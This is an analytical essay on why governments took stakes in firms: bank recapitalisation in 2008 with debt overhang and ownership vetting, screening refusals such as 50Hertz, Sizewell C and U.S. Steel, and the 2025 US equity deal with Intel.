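The new investors pay 10, but the total value of the shares rises by only 5, from 10 to 15. The other 5 goes to the creditors, who now lose less in the bad outcome. To break even, the new investors need shares worth 10, or two-thirds of the bank. The old shareholders' stake then falls in value from 10 to 5, so they would refuse the deal even though no authority vets anyone in this example.

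Investing the 10 of new cash profitably would help the old shareholders, but they would break even only if the bank could turn it into 20.

Vetting makes the deal worse for the old shareholders, but they would refuse it anyway. Suppose vetting costs the investors 1, so they demand shares worth 11. The old shareholders then lose 6. If the regulator abolished vetting, they would still lose 5.

At a healthier bank, the same cost could stop the deal. Suppose the bad outcome has only a 10 percent chance, and the bank can use the 10 of new cash to make loans worth 12. The shares as a whole become worth 10.8 more, because shareholders get the 12 nine times out of ten. The new investors need 10 of this, which leaves the old shareholders a gain of 0.8. If vetting raises the investors' demand to 11, the old shareholders lose 0.2 and turn the deal down. Vetting is therefore more likely to have stopped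 investment in fairly sound banks than in those closest to failure.

Bank holding companies owed enough for debt overhang to be a serious problem. Coates and Scharfstein calculated that the four largest had $440 billion of long-term debt, not counting their subsidiaries' debts. At the end of January 2009, the four companies' shares were worth a total of $238 billion.

Their preferred remedy for the more troubled banks was to swap debt for shares. In the first example, the creditors could reduce their claim from 100 to 80 in return for half the shares. The bank could then repay them in full even in the bad outcome, and the shares together would be worth 20 on average. The creditors would have 80 of safe debt and 10 of shares, the same total as before, and the old shareholders would still have 10. New investors could then put in 10 and receive shares worth 10 without taking anything from anyone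 else.

Such a swap is hard to carry out, for reasons unrelated to who can own a bank. Each creditor wants to keep its own claims while the others give up theirs. Citigroup also had 82 separate series of notes, and some banks had recently issued bonds with an FDIC guarantee, whose holders had no reason to exchange them.

### Doubtful assets and earlier losses

Investors also struggled to value the banks. Suppose half of all banks have shares worth $10 and half have shares worth $2, and only the banks know which is which. An investor might offer the average, $6. But sound banks, whose shares are worth $10, will not sell at that price, so any bank that accepts probably has shares worth $2. The investor then lowers the offer or withdraws it, and even the sound banks cannot raise money on reasonable terms.

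Black, Floros and Sengupta (2016), in *Raising Capital When the Going Gets Tough*, studied 375 private share sales by listed US banks between 2001 and 2014. Banks with poorer loans were more likely to sell shares in normal years, but less likely to do so during the crisis. Undercapitalised banks did not raise private capital at any point in the period. A growing fear of hidden losses can explain why investors began to avoid banks with poor loans. The ownership rules cannot easily explain this change, because they also applied in normal years.

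Black and colleagues also cite work by Elyasiani and others showing that the stock market reacted negatively when banks announced public share sales and positively when the Treasury invested. A bank's managers could reasonably expect that selling shares would make the bank look weak.

Early investors had done very badly. The private equity firm TPG led an investment in Washington Mutual in April 2008, and the bank failed that September. Washington Mutual was a thrift, so the Bank Holding Company Act's control rules did not apply to it. Funds that had been able to invest had now seen how quickly they could lose their money. Shareholders in the largest banks also did badly. Citigroup's market value fell from about $112 billion at the end of September 2008 to $21 billion at the end of January 2009.

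### The change of September 2008

The Federal Reserve loosened its policy on minority investors on September 22, 2008, three weeks before the Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program (CPP). If the ownership rules were the main obstacle, private investors should then have put more money into banks.

The change was substantial for investors who would accept a passive role. Under a 1982 guideline, a holding of nonvoting shares generally raised questions of control if it exceeded 25 percent of a bank's total equity. The new policy allowed voting and nonvoting shares together to reach just under one-third of total equity if the investor held less than 15 percent of the votes. At Alder, the hypothetical bank that needed $50 million, the most a single investor could supply rose from about $33 million to almost $50 million.

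The policy did much less for investors who wanted influence. They could now talk to managers about strategy and usually have one director, but they could not threaten to sell their shares if the managers ignored them. Willkie's *Federal Reserve Issues Policy Statement Liberalizing the Restrictions on Minority Investments*, a law firm's client memo from the same week, points out that a second director was possible only if another shareholder was already a regulated bank holding company, and that few banks had such a shareholder. The Fed also kept its limits on contracts that restrict a bank's decisions and did not clarify when funds investing together would count as a group.

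French and colleagues cite an early draft of a study by DeYoung and others, which put private equity investment in US banks at only about $400 million in 2008. By 2012 the figure had risen to more than $7 billion. The 2008 figure must depend on a narrow definition, because Corsair Capital's group agreed to invest $7 billion in National City that year. But if the trend is right, most of the increase came well after the rules changed.

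A later version, *Private Equity Investment in U.S. Banks* by DeYoung, Kowalik and Torna, describes investments in 87 listed banks that the Fed's change "made possible". This is compatible with the slow start, because the looser policy may have been necessary for these deals while better information about loans and a recovering economy determined when they happened.

The three weeks before the CPP are too short for a fair test. A fund needs time to examine a bank's loans and negotiate a price, and few would have rushed to do so in the worst weeks of the crisis. From October 14, the CPP also offered banks cheaper capital.

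Some investors did act within those weeks. Berkshire Hathaway put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs in September, and the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ invested in Morgan Stanley in October. Some banks could therefore still raise private capital, and the ownership rules did not stop large investors who were content with a minority position. But both deals involved prominent firms, and neither investor was a private equity fund seeking to run a bank and later sell it. We can infer little from them about how much more money funds that insisted on influence would have invested.

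### Did the Treasury displace private investors?

Government money may itself have reduced private investment. The economist Casey Mulligan argued that the CPP was bound to fail because the state crowds out private buyers when it buys bank capital. The 2009 Baseline Scenario blog post *Casey Mulligan's Straw Man* replied that there was little to crowd out because nobody wanted to buy bank capital at the time.

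Some banks could raise private capital in 2008, including from Berkshire Hathaway, but it was expensive. The Cato Institute (2020) notes that private investors require a much higher return than the Treasury received. An investor who wanted a 10 percent dividend would have cost a bank twice as much as the Treasury did at first. Any bank that qualified for the Treasury's Capital Purchase Program would therefore have had good reason to turn that investor down, even if a regulator would have approved the investment.

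Coates and Scharfstein argued that banks would avoid raising private capital as long as they thought a bailout was possible. Shareholders who waited might get public money on generous terms instead of giving up much of their bank by selling new shares. This could explain some of the reluctance before October 14, when the Treasury first offered money.

The evidence from the following years does not suggest that the CPP displaced private capital on a large scale. Black and colleagues found that private share sales peaked during and just after the crisis. The number of private placements, in which a listed bank sells shares directly to selected investors, almost tripled from 2007 to 2008. Public offerings more than tripled from 2008 to 2009. Weaker banks tended to use private placements, which are also how a private equity fund would normally buy a large stake in a listed bank. So the kind of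 deal most exposed to owner vetting became more common in the crisis, at least by number. (A count of deals does not show how much money each one raised.)

Banks that had received Treasury money were more likely to sell shares to the public later, and some did so before they had repaid the government. Black and colleagues take this as a sign that the Treasury's approval reassured investors. But the CPP screened out many weak banks, so its recipients might have found buyers anyway, and the limits on executive pay gave them a strong reason to raise money and repay. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2011) found that the Treasury's investments did not meaningfully reassure investors about the recipients, but that the 2009 stress tests did.

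### Capital after the stress tests

The stress tests provide the best evidence that large banks could raise private capital without looser ownership rules. In May 2009, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained that the 19 largest bank holding companies could lose about $600 billion over two years if the economy got worse than expected. Ten of them needed a combined $185 billion of ordinary equity or something close to it. They had already taken measures worth about $110 billion and had to find the remaining $74.6 billion by November 9.

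Nine of the ten companies succeeded, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, turned to the Treasury for the rest of the capital it needed. According to the Federal Reserve, the ten companies issued $39 billion of new ordinary shares and other eligible securities, converted $23 billion of preferred stock into ordinary shares and gained $9 billion from selling businesses and assets. Their combined ordinary equity rose by more than $77 billion.

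Only the $39 billion was new money from investors, because converting preferred stock changes the type of capital a bank has without bringing in cash. It was still a large amount to raise in six months. The Fed's policy on minority investors was the same as it had been in October 2008, so the difference between the two periods must have some other cause.

The tests dealt with several of the other obstacles at once. Investors could see an official estimate of each bank's losses, so they had less reason to fear hidden ones. Regulators had also set a deadline, which meant shareholders could no longer refuse new equity merely because part of the benefit would go to creditors. Coates and Scharfstein had recommended this kind of pressure three months earlier. The government had also shown by then that it would support the largest banks, which made their shares safer. It is hard to say how much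 each of these contributed, but none of them changed who could own a bank.

The result applies mainly to large banks, which could sell shares to thousands of investors whose individual stakes were far too small to raise concerns about control. A small bank without listed shares may depend on one or two wealthy backers, and the threshold matters a great deal to them.

Private investors were an important source of capital over the crisis as a whole. French and colleagues calculate that banks received about $392 billion of new capital from 2008 to 2013. The Treasury's bank programmes invested about $245 billion, which leaves at least $147 billion from private sources. The private share may have been larger, because the $392 billion counts only money that reached the banks themselves, and the Treasury often invested in their parent companies. Coates and Scharfstein found that less than $15 billion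 of the first $90 billion that went to the four largest parent companies had reached their main banks as equity by the end of 2008.

### Why the state might have stepped in anyway

In *Efficient Recapitalization*, Philippon and Schnabl (2013) model a banking system that has too little capital even though no law restricts who may invest. The cause is debt overhang, which spreads from one bank to another.

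Suppose a bank can spend 10 on a loan certain to repay 11. Its older assets have an 80 percent chance of paying off. If they fail, the existing creditors take everything the bank has, including the 11. The loan therefore brings shareholders and new lenders only 8.8 on average, less than its cost of 10, so the bank turns down a safe, profitable loan.

When many banks lend less, households have less income and more of them default. The defaults reduce the value of other banks' assets, and those banks then lend less too. An investor deciding whether to put money into one bank ignores this effect on the others. Private investors will therefore supply less capital than the economy needs, even if each of them decides sensibly.

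When a government tries to fill this gap, a bank may stay out of the rescue and wait for others to join, because it would then benefit from a safer economy without giving up any shares. Philippon and Schnabl propose going ahead only if enough banks take part, starting with a few of the largest. Paulson's meeting with the nine large banks resembled this approach.

Other banks may take cheap public money even though they would have made the same loans without it. The government can discourage them by asking for warrants as well as preferred stock. A bank with good prospects would give up the most profit through the warrants, so it is more likely to raise money privately. Philippon and Schnabl tested this in a model with figures based on six large financial companies in December 2008. Without help, the banks in the model made only 73 percent of the investments worth making. Raising this to 100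 percent cost the government 110 percent more than the theoretical minimum with ordinary shares, but only 40 percent more with preferred stock and standard warrants.

Calomiris and Khan criticised the Treasury's warrants for discouraging banks from selling shares to private buyers. Warrants can deter a healthy bank from taking public money, and can also make it harder for a bank that has taken public money to attract private capital.

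The model assumes debt overhang, so it cannot prove that debt overhang caused the shortage in 2008. It also assumes that the government cannot make creditors accept less. If a swap of debt for shares had been practical, as Coates and Scharfstein hoped, the government might have needed to do much less. Philippon and Schnabl cite Swagel's view that the government lacked the legal authority to force such a swap and could not realistically have changed the law during the crisis. Some banks should get no new capital from anyone, and the model gives no reason to rescue a bank that has no worthwhile loans to make.

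### How much vetting can explain

Vetting probably had very little to do with the $125 billion the Treasury put into the first nine banks. The government wanted to act within days and on a scale that no group of private equity funds could have matched. Two of the nine had just found large private investors under the existing rules, and several raised billions more in 2009.

Vetting more plausibly caused the shortage at smaller banks without access to the stock market, because private equity funds were willing to invest where others were not. Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri (2021), in *Private Equity and Financial Stability*, found that private equity investors bought riskier failed banks, particularly in areas where the local banks were also in trouble. In the 60 cases that French and colleagues studied, private equity buyers supplied about $5.4 billion of new capital and saved the FDIC an estimated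 $3.3 billion. Without them, the FDIC would have had to close 24 of the banks and pay off the depositors.

Nobody knows how much more the funds would have invested under looser rules, but the size of the market gives a rough idea. The trade newspaper American Banker, which French and colleagues cite, counted $31 billion of private equity deals in US banks from the start of 2008 to November 2012. If looser rules had doubled that, the extra $31 billion would have equalled about 13 percent of the Treasury's investment in banks, but much of it would have arrived too late to replace money that the Treasury spent in 2008 and 2009. On these figures, vetting might account for a tenth of the public money at most, and probably less.

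The share could be higher among medium-sized banks that were sound enough to attract a fund but too small to raise money easily on the stock market. It is probably low among the smallest banks, because half of all CPP recipients took less than $11 million and a large fund would rarely bother with a deal that small.

Regulators also had good reason to reject some of the capital that vetting kept out. When the FDIC invited new bidders for failed banks in late 2008, many of them proposed unsuitable managers, had no convincing business plan or could not show where their money would come from. Private equity investors used 17 banks to buy failed banks, and none of the 17 has failed. French and colleagues credit the FDIC's caution for this, although the buyers also got their assets cheaply and often with protection against losses. Looser rules might have brought in more capital but also led to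 more bank failures.

The best evidence on whether vetting caused the shortage would be records of deals that were never completed. The Federal Reserve should know which investors asked about control and then gave up, and banks' board papers from 2008 should contain the private offers they received. Debt overhang was the main obstacle if boards mostly refused offers because the price was too low for existing shareholders, whereas vetting was the main obstacle if investors had agreed a price and left when the Fed set its conditions.

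Researchers could also compare banks with thrifts of similar size, capital and loan quality, because thrifts had the looser threshold that Coates and Scharfstein wanted for banks. They would have to allow for the thrifts' heavier exposure to mortgages, which made them less attractive in 2008 for reasons unrelated to ownership. A cluster of individual shareholdings just below 5, 10, 25 or 33 percent would show that the limits kept investors from buying more. Researchers could then check whether the banks with such clusters found other buyers for the rest of the shares they needed to sell. If they did, vetting changed who owned those banks but did not create a shortage of capital for the state to fill.

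## When has the rejection of a private owner led to a state stake?

Formal refusals are easier to study than the bank investments that never happened in 2008. Most come from investment screening, in which governments vet foreign purchases of domestic firms for national security risks. In three prominent cases, Germany, the UK and the US each turned an investor away and then took shares themselves.

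### 50Hertz: a purchase made for want of a veto

50Hertz runs the high-voltage electricity grid in eastern Germany, which supplies about 18 million people. At the start of 2018, the Belgian grid company Elia owned 60 percent of its holding company, Eurogrid, and the Australian infrastructure fund IFM owned 40 percent. IFM wanted to sell, and the state-owned State Grid Corporation of China wanted to buy.

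Elia had a right of pre-emption, which let it buy IFM's shares before an outsider could. In March it used this right to buy a 20 percent stake for €976.5 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Belgium's Elia increases ownership in German grid operator 50Hertz* (2018). In May IFM told Elia that it had agreed to sell its remaining 20 percent stake, again to State Grid.

The German government opposed the sale but could not forbid it because, according to the law firm Dechert's briefing *Germany*, it could review only purchases of 25 percent or more. The government therefore persuaded Elia to use its right again and pass the shares to KfW, a state-owned bank. KfW (2018) announced on July 27 that it was acting for the federal government, which would bear the risk and exercise the shareholder's rights.

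Elia resold the shares "at the same financial conditions", so the government paid roughly what a commercial buyer would have. Bloomberg's *Germany Steps Up Efforts to Rebuff China's Swoop for Assets* valued the stake at about €770 million, but the actual price may have been higher, because Elia had paid much more than that for an equal stake four months earlier.

The case is a poor fit for the claim that strict vetting leads to state ownership, because Germany bought the shares when its vetting law was too weak to stop the sale. With the 15 percent threshold that the economy ministry was then proposing, it could have refused State Grid and left IFM to keep the shares or find another buyer. (That December, Germany lowered the threshold to 10 percent for critical infrastructure.)

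A second German case from the same week supports this reading. On August 1, the cabinet approved a ban on the sale of Leifeld, a toolmaker with about 200 employees, to the Chinese company Yantai Taihai. The ministry had jurisdiction because Yantai Taihai wanted to buy all the shares. The buyer withdrew before the ministry could issue the ban, and Dechert mentions no state purchase. But Leifeld was much less important than a power grid, so the government might not have bought a stake in any case.

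50Hertz also had no funding gap when the state bought its stake. IFM was selling existing shares, so the buyer's money went to IFM and not to the grid.

The ministry called the purchase temporary and said it would resell the stake to a suitable third party. More than seven years later, in February 2026, KfW (2026) still listed the 20 percent holding, along with 24.95 percent of another grid operator, TransnetBW. The government had also agreed to buy 25.1 percent of a third, TenneT Germany, at the same valuation as private investors who had committed up to €9.5 billion. That deal would make it part-owner of three of Germany's four grid operators.

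The stake has also cost the government more than its purchase price. Grid operators are spending heavily on new lines for renewable power, and KfW supplied €120 million of a €600 million capital increase in October 2025 (Eurogrid 2025). The need for public capital therefore arose after the state bought its stake. Private investors were willing to put billions into TenneT, so a shortage of buyers probably does not explain why the government has kept its shares in 50Hertz.

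### Sizewell C: a buyout inside a larger rescue

Sizewell C is a nuclear power station planned for the English coast. In 2022 it was estimated to cost about £20 billion. The French state-controlled utility EDF agreed in 2015 to develop it with China General Nuclear (CGN), which is owned by the Chinese state. EDF held 80 percent and CGN held 20 percent. On November 29, 2022, the UK government announced that it would invest £679 million and own half of the project, with EDF owning the other half and CGN leaving.

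The government negotiated and paid for CGN's departure without formally refusing the company under the screening law. It called the price commercially confidential, but City AM's *UK to buy out China General Nuclear's share of Sizewell C* cites press sources who put it at £100 million, included in the government's total investment. If they were right, only about 15 percent of that investment went on replacing the unwanted owner, and the rest went to the project.

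The state was also planning to take a stake before CGN left. Enerdata's *The UK buys option for 20% stake* describes a separate £100 million option that the government bought in January 2022 and planned to convert into shares if the project went ahead. A nuclear plant takes a decade or more to build and earns nothing from electricity until it is finished. Few private investors will accept that risk without help, whoever the other shareholders are.

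CGN's exit removed the possibility that it would invest more later. But its agreement with EDF covered only the work up to a final investment decision, so nobody can say how much of the construction cost it would have paid. EDF was not going to cover any shortfall itself, saying that the project could proceed only if it raised the necessary finance and came off EDF's balance sheet.

Removing CGN may even have attracted investors. The US had placed the company on an export blacklist in 2019, and some Western funds would probably have avoided a joint project with it. By the time the government took its final investment decision in July 2025, it had found a Canadian pension fund, La Caisse, to take 20 percent and the British energy company Centrica to take 15 percent. The government kept 44.9 percent, the largest share. A new funding model also gave these investors a reason to take part, because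 it provided the project with a regulated income during construction.

The rejected investors in both 50Hertz and Sizewell C were owned by the Chinese state. Germany and the UK therefore took stakes in place of a foreign state, so the two cases provide rather little evidence about what happens when a government turns away private capital.

### U.S. Steel: refusal, then a bargain

Unlike State Grid and CGN, Nippon Steel is a private company from Japan, a U.S. ally. In December 2023 it agreed to buy U.S. Steel, based in Pittsburgh, for $14.1 billion, or about $15 billion including debt. Another potential buyer, the American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, had offered about $7.3 billion that August with the support of the steelworkers' union. U.S. Steel had rejected that offer, and a merger of the two American companies would also have raised serious competition concerns.

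The bid went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and usually up to 45 more to investigate it. It can clear the deal, agree on conditions with the companies to reduce a security risk, or refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

The agencies on CFIUS could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and the committee referred the case to President Biden on December 23, 2024. He blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025, and gave the companies 30 days to abandon it. In his order, he said there was credible evidence that Nippon Steel might threaten national security. Thompson Hine's *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (2025) notes that Biden had promised during the election campaign to reject the sale. In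 a joint statement published by Nippon Steel (2025), the companies replied that the order presented no credible evidence of a security problem and was a political decision.

President Trump, who had also opposed the sale as a candidate, ordered a new review in April. On June 13, he agreed to lift the ban if the companies signed a national security agreement, and they completed the deal five days later. Nippon Steel paid the price it had offered in 2023. It also promised $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and gave the government a golden share.

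The government paid nothing for this share, a single piece of Class G preferred stock. Cravath, a law firm, cites reports that the government cannot sell or transfer it and that it carries no economic benefit. According to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) and PublicSource, U.S. Steel needs consent to:

- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or relocate the company abroad;
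- transfer production or jobs out of the United States;
- close, idle or sell plants before the end of 2035, or its Granite City works in Illinois before the end of 2027;
- reduce the investment that Nippon Steel promised;
- cut employees' base salaries;
- buy competing businesses.

The government can also appoint an independent director. According to The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel*, Nippon Steel wanted these powers to end after three or four years, but officials insisted that the share last forever, though some of the vetoes expire.

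The share gives the government less than the "total control" Trump described to reporters. U.S. Steel can still set prices, choose customers and appoint its own chief executive without government approval. But the vetoes cover most of what a government worried about jobs and domestic supply would want to stop.

While Trump is president, he personally decides whether to give consent. The Treasury and Commerce departments take over when he leaves office. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, thinks this change is arguably just for appearances, since both departments answer to the president.

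The government used its new power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop supplying its Granite City plant with slabs, the thick blocks of steel that the plant processes. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision, so Trump did not have to cast a formal veto. The White House confirmed to Transport Topics that the threat had been made. U.S. Steel, quoted by The Japan Times (2025), said only that it had wanted to maintain flexibility and was pleased to have found a solution. In November Trump named a Commerce Department official, William Kimmitt, to exercise the share's powers for him.

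Nippon Steel, the investor that Biden rejected, came back and supplied all the money for U.S. Steel, so the state did not replace private capital. The US government gained power over U.S. Steel because it could refuse the deal and Nippon Steel was willing to give a lot for approval.

CFIUS normally settles cases by obtaining promises in a contract, rather than a golden share. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it "is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews". The contractual promises can still be extensive. CFIUS measures in 2025 included government-approved directors, requirements to keep facilities in the United States, and a duty to consult officials before certain business decisions. A golden share is stronger mainly because it puts the government's vetoes in the company's charter. Under an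 ordinary contract, the government would more often have to penalise a company after it broke a promise.

### Rejected owners with private successors

In other cases, the authorities forced out an owner and a private buyer took its place.

| Business | Owner forced to sell | Buyer | Value | Time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales | Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent | Vishay, a US chipmaker | $177 million | 16 months |
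| Grindr, a US dating app | Kunlun, a Chinese games company | San Vicente, a group of investors | About $608 million | Over a year |
| TikTok's US business | ByteDance, a Chinese internet company | A group led by Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX | About $14 billion | 21 months |

The sale of Newport Wafer Fab is the closest comparison with Sizewell C. The UK government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory on November 16, 2022, thirteen days before it announced its investment in Sizewell C. The government considered both assets important to national security and objected to Chinese influence over both. The chip factory was already operating and cost a tiny fraction of what a nuclear plant does, so another company in the industry could afford to buy it.

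Grindr was also easy to resell. CFIUS reportedly feared that a Chinese owner could obtain users' personal data, including their messages and HIV status. Any buyer without ties to China would resolve that concern, and the app made money. The government did not need to decide how Grindr should run its business after the sale.

State ownership was a real possibility for TikTok. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. In early 2025, Trump first proposed that the United States own half of a joint venture, then suggested that a new sovereign wealth fund might buy the app. But the US government received no shares when the deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The government of Abu Dhabi backs MGX, so a foreign state gained a stake.

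Sometimes nobody has to replace a rejected buyer. Trump blocked the sale of the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor to a Chinese-backed fund in 2017 and Broadcom's bid for its rival Qualcomm in 2018. Both targets were listed companies, and their existing shareholders kept their shares. Such a refusal deprives the firm of capital only if the buyer had also promised new investment, as Nippon Steel had.

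### How often screening leads to a state stake

All of these cases are well known, and appear here, because of how they ended. The split between three state stakes and three forced private sales therefore does not show how often rejections lead to state ownership. The annual reports of the screening authorities are a better guide to that.

In 2025, CFIUS handled 207 full notices and 140 declarations, a shorter form of filing. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices but refiled 51, usually to gain time to negotiate security conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no acceptable conditions or the companies refused its terms. Presidential orders prohibited two more deals, so security concerns ended about nine in total.

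From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices with CFIUS, and presidents decided nine cases, about one for every 250 notices. (There were fewer separate deals, because CFIUS counts a deal again when the companies refile it.) Of the deals that presidents blocked, the U.S. Steel deal seems to be the only one that left the US government with a share in the company.

In the UK, most reviews end without intervention. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) counts 1,220 notified deals reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. The government examined 54 of these more closely, along with six that the parties had not notified. It made nine final orders, allowing eight deals with conditions and blocking one. Buyers withdrew from four other deals. So even if all five blocked or withdrawn deals had led to a state purchase, that would be fewer than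 one in 200 reviews.

These figures do not show who owned each company afterwards. CFIUS's examples of the conditions it imposed in 2025 do not include state shareholding, although the report's totals include an agreement that closely matches the U.S. Steel deal. The absence of state stakes from the examples is therefore weak evidence that no other deal involved one.

Counts of screening refusals also omit state purchases made outside the formal process. The German government bought into 50Hertz because the screening law did not cover the sale, and the UK negotiated CGN's exit from Sizewell C. The counts also exclude investors who never apply because they expect a refusal.

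A fairer test would track what happened to the company after every rejected deal. Researchers could start in the UK, where the government must publish a notice of each final order. They could look up who owns each company now and whether it later received public money. In the US they would have to start with presidential orders, because CFIUS must generally keep its cases confidential.

### What separates the two groups

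These cases are few and were chosen by outcome, so any explanation is a guess that needs checking against other cases. The number of eligible buyers probably matters most when a business needs a lot of new capital. Many investors could afford Grindr, and several groups competed for TikTok. Sizewell C needed tens of billions of pounds and offered no quick return, so even a small shareholder was hard to replace. However, 50Hertz probably had plenty of potential buyers, given how much private money later went into TenneT.

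Time pressure better explains the German state's stake in 50Hertz. The government had about two months between IFM's notice to Elia in May and KfW's purchase in July. The forced sales of Newport Wafer Fab, Grindr and TikTok each took more than a year, and the unwanted owner kept running the business while it looked for a buyer. A government has much less reason to spend its own money if it can wait, or if it has the power to refuse a buyer and leave the shares with their current owner.

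A government can wait for an acceptable owner only if the business can do without a settled one for a while, or if the country could tolerate losing the business. The US could manage without a dating app, but Germany would not risk its power supply, and the UK did not want to delay a nuclear plant meant to serve 6 million homes. Neither the grid nor the nuclear project was about to collapse, so the banks of 2008 are a much better example of firms that a government rescues because it cannot let them fail.

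None of these conditions explains the U.S. Steel case. The review took a year and a half, a domestic competitor had already made a bid, and Nippon Steel was offering more money than any other bidder. Officials wanted to influence what the company did after the sale, and the law let them withhold approval until the companies accepted their terms. Wider vetting powers would have let Germany avoid buying a stake in 50Hertz, but they can also make bargains like the U.S. Steel one more common, even where private capital is plentiful.

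## Why has the US government taken shares in Intel and other strategic firms since 2025?

Two months after the US government received its golden share in U.S. Steel, it agreed to take 433.3 million ordinary shares in Intel, one of the few American companies that still make advanced computer chips. No regulator had blocked a buyer for Intel, and private investors were still putting money into it. The government paid for the shares with grants it had promised the company but not yet paid out.

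### The terms of the Intel deal

In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion in grants and other support to bring chip production back to the United States. Intel won the largest award. The Biden administration promised it up to $7.9 billion for factories in four states, and up to $3 billion more for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for military and intelligence use. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. To collect the rest it had to reach milestones, such as finishing a building or starting production.

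On August 22, 2025, Intel and the Commerce Department replaced this arrangement. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government would release the rest of the main award quickly and pay the Secure Enclave money as Intel earned it. Intel would issue shares in return for both.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the main CHIPS Act award | $5.7 billion | 274.6 million, issued as Intel received the money | $20.74 |
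| Secure Enclave | Up to $3.2 billion | 158.7 million, placed in escrow | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.9 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

The government receives shares from escrow as Intel receives each Secure Enclave payment. When Intel's eligibility for these payments ends, the government gets half of any remaining shares for free, and Intel cancels the other half.

Both sides describe the stake as 9.9 percent of Intel. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit against Intel's board and the Commerce Department, shows that this percentage is based on the number of shares before the deal. The stake is about 9 percent of the larger number of shares after the deal.

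The government also received a warrant for another 240.5 million shares at $20, or about 5 percent of the enlarged company. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, and only within five years. The warrant thus penalizes a sale of the foundry, and the penalty grows with Intel's share price. At the price of $62.54 in early December 2026, the government would gain about $10 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Any buyer of the foundry would have to offer enough to make up for that loss. The government can therefore discourage a change of owner without a vetting law or any examination of the buyer.

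The government has no seat on Intel's board and must normally vote as the board recommends. It may vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement, make it hard for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception could cover many proposals, since the government can largely decide what damages the relationship.

The voting rule protects Intel from officials who want to pick its directors, but Paisner objects that it also makes it harder for other shareholders to replace them. If the government votes 9 percent of the shares for the board and everyone else votes too, opponents need about 55 percent of the remaining shares to win.

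The government could not sell its shares for the first year. After that, it may sell them only in offerings to a wide range of investors, which should stop it from selling a large block to a favoured buyer. As with the bank contracts of 2008, the government can amend the agreement on its own to comply with new federal law.

Intel got lighter conditions in return for the shares. It no longer had to meet the old milestones to receive the $5.7 billion, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that the government also gave up its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion and to share in Intel's profits from the subsidised projects. The government gained shares but lost much of its power to make Intel build the factories that the grants were for.

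The think tank ITIF opposed the idea the day before the deal. In *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), ITIF points out that Congress offered grants to cover the extra cost of making chips in the United States rather than abroad. If a factory costs $10 billion abroad and $13 billion at home, a $3 billion grant makes the two equally attractive. But if the company must give up $3 billion of shares in return, the American factory costs its owners $13 billion again.

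The deal's cost to Intel's other shareholders depends on whether the government would have paid the grants anyway. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion. If Intel would have received the full $8.9 billion without the deal, its shareholders gave up $11 billion of stock for faster payment and fewer conditions. If the government would never have paid, the shareholders lost $2.1 billion by selling that stock for $8.9 billion. If the two cases were equally likely, the expected loss would be about $6.6 billion. These figures exclude the lighter conditions and the government's goodwill, which may have been worth a lot.

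Intel told investors that the deal could hurt the company. It earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and foreign governments might treat it differently with the US government as a major shareholder. Other public bodies that had given it grants might also ask for shares. Potential partners might avoid a company whose largest shareholder could change the laws governing it.

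### Two weeks in August 2025

The administration had considered taking a stake in Intel for months. According to *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, officials held early talks with Intel's board in 2025, but the board wanted more than the officials would give. Trump had told Congress in March that the CHIPS Act was a "horrible, horrible thing", and Intel warned investors that spring that it could not be sure when the government would pay.

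Intel lost $19 billion in 2024, and its manufacturing business lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March, announced he would cut 15 percent of the workforce, cancel billions in planned investment and further delay a large factory in Ohio.

On August 7, after a senator questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies, Trump demanded on social media that he resign immediately. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11. Trump later said he told Tan that the United States should get 10 percent of Intel, and that Tan replied, "I would consider that."

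On August 18, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, called Intel's finance chief about the proposed exchange. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Intel's notes of his remarks, which became public through Paisner's lawsuit. Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

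The same day, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares, at a reported $23 each.

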